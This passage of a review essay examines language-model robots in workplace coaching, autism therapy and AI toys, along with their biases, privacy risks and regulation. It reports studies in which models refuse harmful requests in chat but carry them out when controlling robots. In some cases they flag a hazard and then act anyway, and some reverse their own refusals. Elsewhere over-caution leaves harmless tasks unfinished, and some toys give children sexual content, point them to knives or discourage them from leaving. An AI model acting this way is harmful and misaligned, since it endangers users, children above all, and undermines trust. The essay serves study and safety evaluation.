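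People complained most often about the script, because they had hoped for a real exchange. Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes (2024) returned to the same company with a coach that used an OpenAI language model (*Appropriateness of LLM-equipped Robotic Well-being Coach Language in the Workplace*). Seventeen employees each had a weekly session of about ten minutes for four weeks. After each answer, a separate program determined whether the robot should summarise, ask a follow-up question or move on to another memory.

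The robot could now ask about what people had said, but it often asked the wrong thing. When one man mentioned playing the guitar, it asked how many times a week he practised, which made him feel he should have practised more. A woman compared her session to a job interview. Another wanted to share an achievement, a presentation she had given, but a small transcription error led the robot to credit it to "Dave", which she saw as an example of gender inequality.

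Five employees, however, described the robot as calming, and some praised its follow-up questions. Everyone had the same coach, so the study can't show whether the language model improved on the script. Spitale and colleagues also cite an experiment that compared a human coach with a remotely operated robot over five weeks. People responded well to both but found the human more likeable and intelligent.

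### Working alliance

In therapy, the "working alliance" is the bond between a client and a helper, along with their agreement on goals and how to reach them. Clients who have a stronger alliance with a human therapist tend to have better results, so researchers have begun to measure the alliance between people and robots.

In *A Hybrid Rule- and Large Language Model–Based Embodied Voice Assistant (GRACE)*, Vinay, Uetova and colleagues (2025) describe a bright yellow plastic robot whose face blinks and smiles on a small screen. They designed GRACE for people with early dementia but first tested it with 21 healthy adults aged 60 or over. In one session of 10 to 15 minutes, it chatted about hobbies and home towns, played a game with animal sounds, read out a shopping list to remember and guided a breathing exercise. A language model wrote the replies in the opening chat and helped judge the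 memory task, while fixed rules ran the game and the breathing exercise.

The alliance score averaged 5.49, but the paper is unclear about whether the scale had 6 or 7 points. It describes the six questions as using a 6-point scale, yet tests the answers against 4, the midpoint of a 7-point scale. A score of 5.49 would be nearly perfect on a 6-point scale but only good on a 7-point scale.

Several of the questions were also poorly suited to the session. Participants rated whether GRACE cared about them even when they did things it disapproved of, and whether it was working on their problem in the right way. But they had come without a problem and spent 15 minutes on games and exercises. Their high ratings may therefore reflect politeness or a general liking for the robot more than a therapeutic alliance. One participant described its attention as "pseudo-interest". The study had no comparison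 group and measured no treatment outcome, so it is unclear whether the link between alliance and recovery in human therapy holds for robots.

### Why autism therapists use simple faces

Many autistic children find human facial expressions hard to read. The eyes, brows and mouth move together, often only briefly, and the same smile can mean different things. A robot with a rigid face, such as NAO, gives far fewer of these signals and can repeat a gesture in exactly the same way as often as a child wants.

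*Tackling the Scaffolding Paradox* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that simple robots might help autistic children because simplified cues and predictable behaviour leave a child with less to process. It cites studies of NAO and Keepon, another simple robot, that reported more eye contact, turn-taking and engagement. Therapists already use puppets and cartoon characters in a similar way, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. If the explanation is right, a realistic face with fast-moving lips would work less well for some of these children.

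Few results test the explanation directly. *Psychological perspectives on robotic assisted pivotal response treatment in autism* compared Pepper with a human instructor and found that children's emotions were steadier with the robot, probably because it was new, consistent and predictable. Any benefit from novelty could fade as children get used to the robot, while a benefit from predictability could last. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Social and Psychological Enhancement of Students*, a review, mentions a study in which joint attention improved while children gradually paid less attention to NAO. It also reports that the humanoid iCub improved children's understanding of what other people think, whereas the much simpler Cozmo did not. A simpler robot is therefore not always better, although these two differ in far more than their faces.

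### Trials of robot-assisted autism therapy

*Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, December 2025) reports the largest recent trials, which compared therapy that included a robot with conventional therapy. In both kinds of therapy, children practised imitation, turn-taking and joint attention (attending to the same thing as another person, for example by following their gaze). In the first trial, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 years had 12 sessions in a clinic, two a week. In the second, 63 children with an average age of 5.9 years had five sessions with a simpler, portable set-up designed for schools or homes.

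Outcomes with and without the robot were equivalent in both trials, even though children in the first trial were significantly more engaged with the robot. Greater attention therefore does not necessarily mean more learning.

Equivalence is also a modest finding, because the researchers compared the robot with conventional therapy, not with no treatment. Some of the children's progress could have come from growing older or getting used to the tests, and two treatments that both do little would also look equivalent. Five sessions may be too few to show a difference. According to Byford, in *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism*, a therapist supervised the robot, so it would save labour only if it let one therapist see more children. The results are recent, but the project ran from 2014 to 2019, so they can't be evidence about robots with language models.

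Smaller trials have given more varied results. *Information and communication technologies-based interventions for children with autism spectrum conditions* describes a trial by Marino and colleagues in which children had ten sessions of group therapy, with or without NAO as a second therapist. The children who had NAO improved more at recognising and understanding emotions, but only 14 children took part. In a trial by So and colleagues, children watched NAO perform short plays such as "Doctor and Patient" and then joined in. Their joint attention improved more than a comparison group's.

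*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* combined five randomised trials with a total of 151 autistic children. The estimated average benefit for social communication was moderate, at 0.45 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.42, so the robots may have had no effect or even made things worse. The trials also used different measures, from counts of gestures to questionnaires. Two trials with large benefits counted gestures and joint attention. In a third, eye contact improved about as much with a human therapist as with a robot.

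### Whether the skills carry over to people

A child who learns to take turns with a robot gains little if they can't also do it with people. Robots are simpler and more predictable than classmates, which makes practice easier but could make it harder for the child to use the skill with other children. Researchers therefore need to test children with people, away from the robot, and preferably some time later.

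In a Dutch trial, *Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism*, van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues (2021) assigned 73 children aged three to eight to a therapy for social communication, the same therapy with a NAO robot, or their usual treatment. Parents and teachers rated the children's everyday social skills, and assessors who didn't know which group each child was in rated their overall functioning. At the end of the 20 weeks, these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, according to Physician's Weekly.

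Yet *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* and *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children* (Hedrih, 2025) both report that the robot group improved more than the other two. The accounts are consistent because the larger gains appeared at the follow-up three months later. Children may have needed time to use their new skills with other people. But the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because a treatment's advantage rarely emerges only after the treatment has ended, and because parents knew whether their child had worked with a robot.

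Brian Scassellati and colleagues published the best-known home study in 2018. Twelve autistic children played social games with a robot and a family member for half an hour a day over a month. Their joint attention with adults improved even when the robot was absent, and parents reported more eye contact and more attempts to communicate. However, the study had no comparison group, and a month of daily games with a parent might have helped without a robot. Home studies tend to be small because each family needs its own robot. Kian and colleagues mention another, by Clabaugh and colleagues, with 17 participants.

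In *A randomized controlled trial of the effects of dog-assisted versus robot dog-assisted therapy*, Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen (2025) gave 24 children with autism or Down syndrome five sessions with a live dog and 21 children similar sessions with a robot dog. Another 20 had no treatment. According to *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum*, the live dog improved children's ability to manage emotions and respond to those of others more than either the robot or no treatment did. Some children responded strongly to the robot, so it may work well for a particular child even though the live dog did better on average.

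In *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity*, Han, Weng and Xu (2026) report that there is still little evidence on whether skills carry over, how long they last or whether autistic people find such therapy acceptable. They also warn that the therapy's aims may conflict with what autistic people want. For instance, a programme that rewards eye contact may teach a child to look at people in a way that feels uncomfortable, and the increase in eye contact would be recorded as success.

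### Language models in autism therapy

Recent projects that put a language model into a robot for autistic children are at a much earlier stage. *Echo-Teddy* (2025) describes a prototype meant to help autistic students practise conversation. Its developers drew on their own reflections and expert interviews, which are useful for improving a design but don't show whether students benefit.

*Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (2025) tried MiRo-E, a robot that looks like a small animal, with parents and children with neurodevelopmental disorders, a group of conditions that includes autism. The robot joined each parent and child while they worked together on deliberately stressful tasks. Under a person's supervision, the language model produced suggestions for calming both of them. The researchers describe how parent, child and robot interacted and the technical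 problems they met, but they did not run a controlled trial.

Spitale and colleagues cite a study in which Cho and colleagues tried a language model, without a robot, in therapy for autistic adolescents. The model couldn't match a human therapist's emotional understanding or ability to adapt to the individual. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so this may no longer hold.

A language model answers differently each time, so a robot that uses one loses some of the predictability that made simple robots attractive for autistic children. Even if it converses better, it may not suit them. One compromise is to let the model choose among phrases and gestures the child already knows, and to introduce new ones gradually. Children who manage well with the fixed phrases could then practise with more varied ones, which would make talking to the robot more like talking to people.

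## Harmful output, privacy and the rules that apply

A language model can produce insults, biased judgements or dangerous instructions on a phone or in a robot, but a robot's body makes some of these harms worse. The robot speaks the words aloud, even to children too young to read, and it can turn the model's choices into facial expressions or movements. Its cameras and microphones also pick up the whole room, including people who never chose to talk to it.

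Other harms are no greater with a robot than in a text chat, and some may be smaller. A false statement about a drug, for example, is equally false in both. Powers and colleagues found that people said less about their bad behaviour to a robot than to an agent drawn on a screen, so people may tell a robot fewer secrets, although it records more of the home.

### Discriminatory choices

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested whether language models would make a robot treat people differently because of who they are. The researchers, from King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham, wrote short prompts about a robot's task. One said that the robot could stand at a close, moderate or far distance, and left the model to complete a sentence about how far it would stand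 from a German person. The researchers then changed the description to cover other nationalities, as well as gender, ethnicity, religion, disability and age. They took the most probable completion as the robot's choice:

choice = the option with the highest P(option | prompt)

The researchers tested an early version of GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open model. Of their results, those on facial expressions are the most relevant to robots with moving faces. Mistral chose disgust as the facial expression for people described as Iraqi, Christian, Muslim or Jewish, and fear for Arabs. GPT-3.5 chose sadness for blind and paralysed people, but when the researchers added "pity" to the list, it chose that for blind people instead. GPT-3.5 also gave blind and paralysed people a low trust rating as workmates.

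The bias varied in direction. GPT-3.5 gave a low rescue priority to white and able-bodied people. Petrova (2025), in *LLM-powered robots are prone to discriminatory and dangerous behavior*, reports that models asked women to cook or do laundry and men to carry a heavy box. This held for GPT-3.5 on average, but Mistral slightly preferred women for all three jobs.

The prompts named a personal characteristic and forced the model to pick from a short list, so the results don't show how often a working robot would discriminate. But robots can receive information about personal characteristics. Pozzi and colleagues gave their robot a profile of each person, and a camera could supply much more.

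Both models are obsolete, but newer ones may have the same problem. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) examined 19,800 decisions by 11 newer models. Bias largely disappeared when the call made the priority clear, but it remained when the severity was ambiguous. Gender bias was much stronger in Mandarin, and race bias was stronger in English. The study did not involve robots, but many of a social robot's choices, such as whom to greet first or how warmly to smile, have no clearly right answer, so bias may persist in them too.

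### Dangerous instructions

In a separate test, Azeem and colleagues asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to rate tasks for a robot. The list included 31 harmful tasks as well as ordinary household and office work.

| Number of failures | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Copilot (GPT-4) | Gemini | HuggingChat (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful task rated acceptable | 8 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmful task rated feasible | 17 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
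| Impossible task rated feasible | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

All four accepted an instruction to take away people's mobility aids, such as wheelchairs, without permission. The impossible tasks included sorting people into criminals and non-criminals by their appearance.

The researchers call a model unsafe if it fails even once. This is a reasonable standard for releasing a robot but a poor way to compare models, especially because each model was tested only once on each version of the test. The second row of the table is also hard to interpret, because theft is feasible for a robot with arms, and rating it as feasible doesn't mean the model would carry it out. The acceptability ratings are better evidence, although they too were collected without a robot performing any of the actions.

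Newer experiments let models control a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on five harmful instructions, first in text and then while the models controlled a two-armed robot. Most of the instructions sounded harmless, such as putting a can on a burner when the can held compressed air. The models refused 73% of the text requests but only 18% to 25% of the requests when they controlled a simulated robot. On the real robot, six models refused in 18% of the 612 trials in which they set the grippers' position. One of the six, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused every text request but none on the real robot.

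The models often failed to recognise an object through the camera. Even when the researchers told them what the objects were, the models refused in only 18% of simulated trials, so recognition errors can't fully explain the low refusal rate.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested models with instructions that were harmless on their own but dangerous in the scene, such as an operator asking the robot to move a knife when the only free surface was a child's toy box. Across six models, the rate of unsafe actions was 14% when the model advised an imaginary robot and 47% when it controlled a simulated arm. The increase came from the three open models, one of which, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no measurable increase.

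This conflicts with Sun and colleagues' finding that every model refused less often once it controlled a robot. Both experiments tested GPT-6 Astra, so a difference in models can't fully explain the conflict. The tasks, their wording and the robots' controls also differed. One experiment used only 11 tasks and the other only five, so a few unusual tasks could have a large effect on the results.

In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before it acted. A robot could therefore warn someone correctly and still do the dangerous thing. Models can also reverse a refusal, and Alt found that this was about twice as common in robot control as in chat. Other failures may come from too much caution. When they controlled the robot, the two OpenAI models left 20% and 28% of harmless tasks unfinished, although the simulator caused some of these failures.

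Laboratory robot arms are very different from a companion robot in a home, and a Furhat has no arms, so it cannot pour anything. The findings still matter for social robots because a developer may test a model in a text chat and assume that the robot will be equally safe.

### What talking toys told testers

Children's toys are probably the cheapest and most widely sold products that combine a language model with a body. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, included such toys in its annual safety tests, reported in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). One of them, FoloToy's $99 teddy bear Kumma, held long conversations about sex and told testers where to find knives and matches.

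OpenAI, which supplied the model, suspended FoloToy a day after the report, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its Kumma bear, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that when PIRG tested seven toys a year later, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

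Another company, Alilo, failed to fix its plastic bunny for children as young as three. Alilo said in December 2025 that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed" review, but in 2026 the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers and also told testers where to find bleach, knives and plastic bags. A $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs also gave sexually explicit answers, along with a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as a conversation went on.

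These answers were harmful even though they weren't wrong. The panda's list of places was presumably accurate, so a child who followed it would have been relying on correct advice. Researchers therefore can't use a measure of calibrated trust to detect correct answers that a child should never receive.

Common Sense Media, a non-profit organisation that reviews media for families, tested three AI toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable". Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that 27% of the toys' responses were unsuitable for children, including content about self-harm, drugs and unsafe role play. The toys might also tell a child that they loved him or her.

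That 27% depends on what the testers asked. Adults looking for failures will find more of them than a child who wants a story, so the figure doesn't measure how often these toys say unsuitable things at home. But it is a serious failure if a toy for three-year-olds explains where to find bleach even once.

The tests also found features that keep children talking. Two toys sometimes discouraged testers from leaving, according to PIRG's 2025 report, which FlowingData (2025) quotes. Straight Arrow News' *Dangerous imported AI toys on the market this holiday season* reports that none of the toys let parents limit how long a child used them.

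Responsibility is unclear because one company makes the toy and another supplies the model. NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* reports that OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek say children under 13 shouldn't use their main chatbots, yet toy makers use models from leading AI companies in products for much younger children. In November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of the toys until independent tests show that they are safe. Amazon answered that it requires sellers to follow the law. toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's moved to withdraw two of the toys that PIRG had tested.

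Critics disagree about whether the toys are worth fixing. When Mattel delayed its AI toy, the advocacy group Fairplay urged the company to abandon it. PIRG saw possible benefits, such as learning support tailored to each child, according to The National (2025).

### What a robot records and where the data go

A robot needs a microphone to talk with someone and usually a camera to look at them. A voice recording can reveal who is speaking and how they feel, and the video may show faces, medicines on a table or a neighbour at the door. Software can add guesses, such as a label for the person's emotion, and a robot that stores a wrong guess may keep acting on it.

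People can't always tell when a robot is recording. In PIRG's 2026 tests, the Curio Grok rocket and the Ropet robotic pet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The Ropet also took unexpected photographs of a researcher, even in Minor Mode, which its maker says prevents new photographs. A lens cover would be more trustworthy than a setting like this because people can see whether it is closed.

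The data usually travel along the same chain as the conversation:

microphone and camera → robot company → speech recogniser → language model provider → stored transcript or summary

A robot's data may pass through several companies, each with its own rules about how long to keep it. If a company closes, as Moxie's maker did, owners also need to know who holds the recordings.

Running the language model on a computer in the home keeps conversations away from outside companies. But this normally requires an open model, and the three open models Alt tested were the ones that became much less safe when they controlled a robot. A family that chooses a local model for privacy may therefore need extra safeguards, at least if the robot can move things.

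Visitors such as grandchildren, cleaners and nurses are the hardest case because they have not accepted the terms of service, as the owner may have. European data protection law exempts people who process data for purely personal or household purposes, but not the companies that provide the means of doing so. A company therefore needs its own legal basis for storing a visitor's voice, and generally needs the visitor's explicit consent to use a face or voice to identify them. In the United States, federal law requires online services aimed at children to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from anyone under 13, but the parents of a friend who comes to play have usually not given it. A robot could announce that it is recording and offer a guest mode that stores nothing, though a resident with dementia may not remember the announcement.

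### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act applies to AI systems on any device, so it covers what a physical robot says. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit a person's age, disability or social situation, to distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban could apply to a robot that persuaded a confused man to hand over his savings, but probably not to one that made its owner a little sad at parting.

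Article 5 also bans inferring emotions from faces, voices and other biometric data at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A robot coach in an office may ask employees how they feel, but its software is generally not allowed to infer this from their expressions. Such inference is legal in homes and care homes, although since August 2026 organisations that use such software have had to tell the people exposed to it.

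Since August 2026, Article 50 has also required AI systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. This exception fits chatbots better than robots, because a white plastic humanoid is obviously a machine, but its appearance doesn't reveal whether a language model or a hidden person is choosing its words.

Article 14 of the Act mentions over-reliance directly. It requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. This protects users only when someone else oversees the system, so it doesn't help an older person who uses a robot at home without such oversight. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

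New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours during it, that they aren't communicating with a human. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The law covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and discussing personal matters. That probably includes companion robots such as ElliQ, which New York's Office for the Aging has given to older residents.

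California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and a reminder every three hours to take a break for users known to be minors. It exempts voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotion, which implies that a device that does both is covered. California also plans to pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16 from 1 January, according to toynews-online.biz.

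China's rules address emotional dependence most directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other authorities adopted measures on humanlike interactive AI in April 2026 (on the 10th, according to Digital Policy Alert), and the measures took effect on 15 July. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that prompted them. A draft from December 2025 prohibited companies from making dependence a design goal and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

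Under China's final measures, companies must assess safety before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. A small maker of care robots might never have enough users to trigger the second assessment. The measures cover services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with the public, which probably includes a companion robot's conversation. China Daily reports that the measures give older people special protection but also support using the technology in their care.

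Safety standards for robots deal mainly with physical harm, so a robot could meet every limit on speed and force and still tell someone to take the wrong dose of a medicine. ISO 13482, an international standard from 2014, covers personal care robots that carry people, help them move or do jobs around the home. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes a second edition, listed as a final draft, that extends the standard to other service robots and sets requirements for physical contact with people. iTeh Standards notes that the second edition excludes medical and industrial uses.

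| Rule | Physical robots | Emotional dependence | Following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | yes, through their AI | only if manipulation is likely to cause significant harm | only through supervisors of high-risk systems, and not yet |
| New York companion law | probably | reminders | no |
| California companion law | probably | reminders for minors | no |
| California toy pause (from January) | talking toys | stops new sales | no |
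| China's measures | probably | yes | not directly |
| ISO 13482 | yes, their physical safety | no | no |

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Lawmakers have favoured reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Such reminders are honest, and requiring them would rule out prompts like the one that allowed the Pepper robot in Pinto-Bernal and colleagues' study to lie about being an AI. But there is little reason to expect them to reduce attachment or over-reliance. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew attached to a chatbot that most of them didn't think was conscious. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, people relied on language models more than on human advisers, so a reminder that a machine is speaking could make its advice more persuasive.

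A reminder that comes after three hours suits chatbots better than robots. Conversations with Ameca and ARI, for example, were far too short to trigger one.

A robot could instead say when it is unsure. The closest evidence comes from the experiment with law-school problems, where highlighting the uncertain parts of a written answer reduced over-reliance but generally didn't make reliance more appropriate. Speech may work less well because a listener can't look back at the doubtful part. The method also fails when the model is confidently wrong.

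The evidence that plainer faces and bodies help is mixed. In the virtual emergency, fewer students followed the machine-like robot than the humanoid, but about half still did. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiment, making the robot less humanlike made little difference. Judging by the experiment with a warm chatbot, a less friendly manner may help more than a plainer face, but Scott-Sharoni's results suggest that a mechanical voice can also be persuasive.

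The case for limiting use is stronger for toys than for robots used by adults. PIRG found that toys' filters weakened during long conversations, so shorter sessions give a toy less opportunity to produce harmful output. Among adults, heavy chatbot use is associated with loneliness, but no trial described here has tested whether limits make people less lonely. For someone who uses a robot for company late at night, a limit might only take that away.

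Human review works only if the reviewer can act in time. The clinicians who read transcripts in Kian and colleagues' therapy study could find bad advice only after the robot had given it. Automatic checks are faster. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes "guards", programs that inspect each movement and can change or block it before the robot makes it. A guard that limits how far an arm moves can't detect that the arm is holding bleach, so Alt suggests a monitor that also identifies the objects.

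The best evidence on wrong advice supports showing people the right answer, as Jones and colleagues did after each conversation in their first experiment. A care worker could similarly review the robot's recent advice with its user each week and correct any mistakes. This would take time and help less with people who forget the corrections.

Azeem and colleagues want robots to be independently certified before they work with vulnerable people, to standards at least as high as those for a new drug or medical device. Some models behave very differently in chat than when they control a robot, so the certifier would have to test the finished robot. It would also have to repeat the test after every major change to the model, since Kumma's answers improved within a year and Alilo's repair failed.
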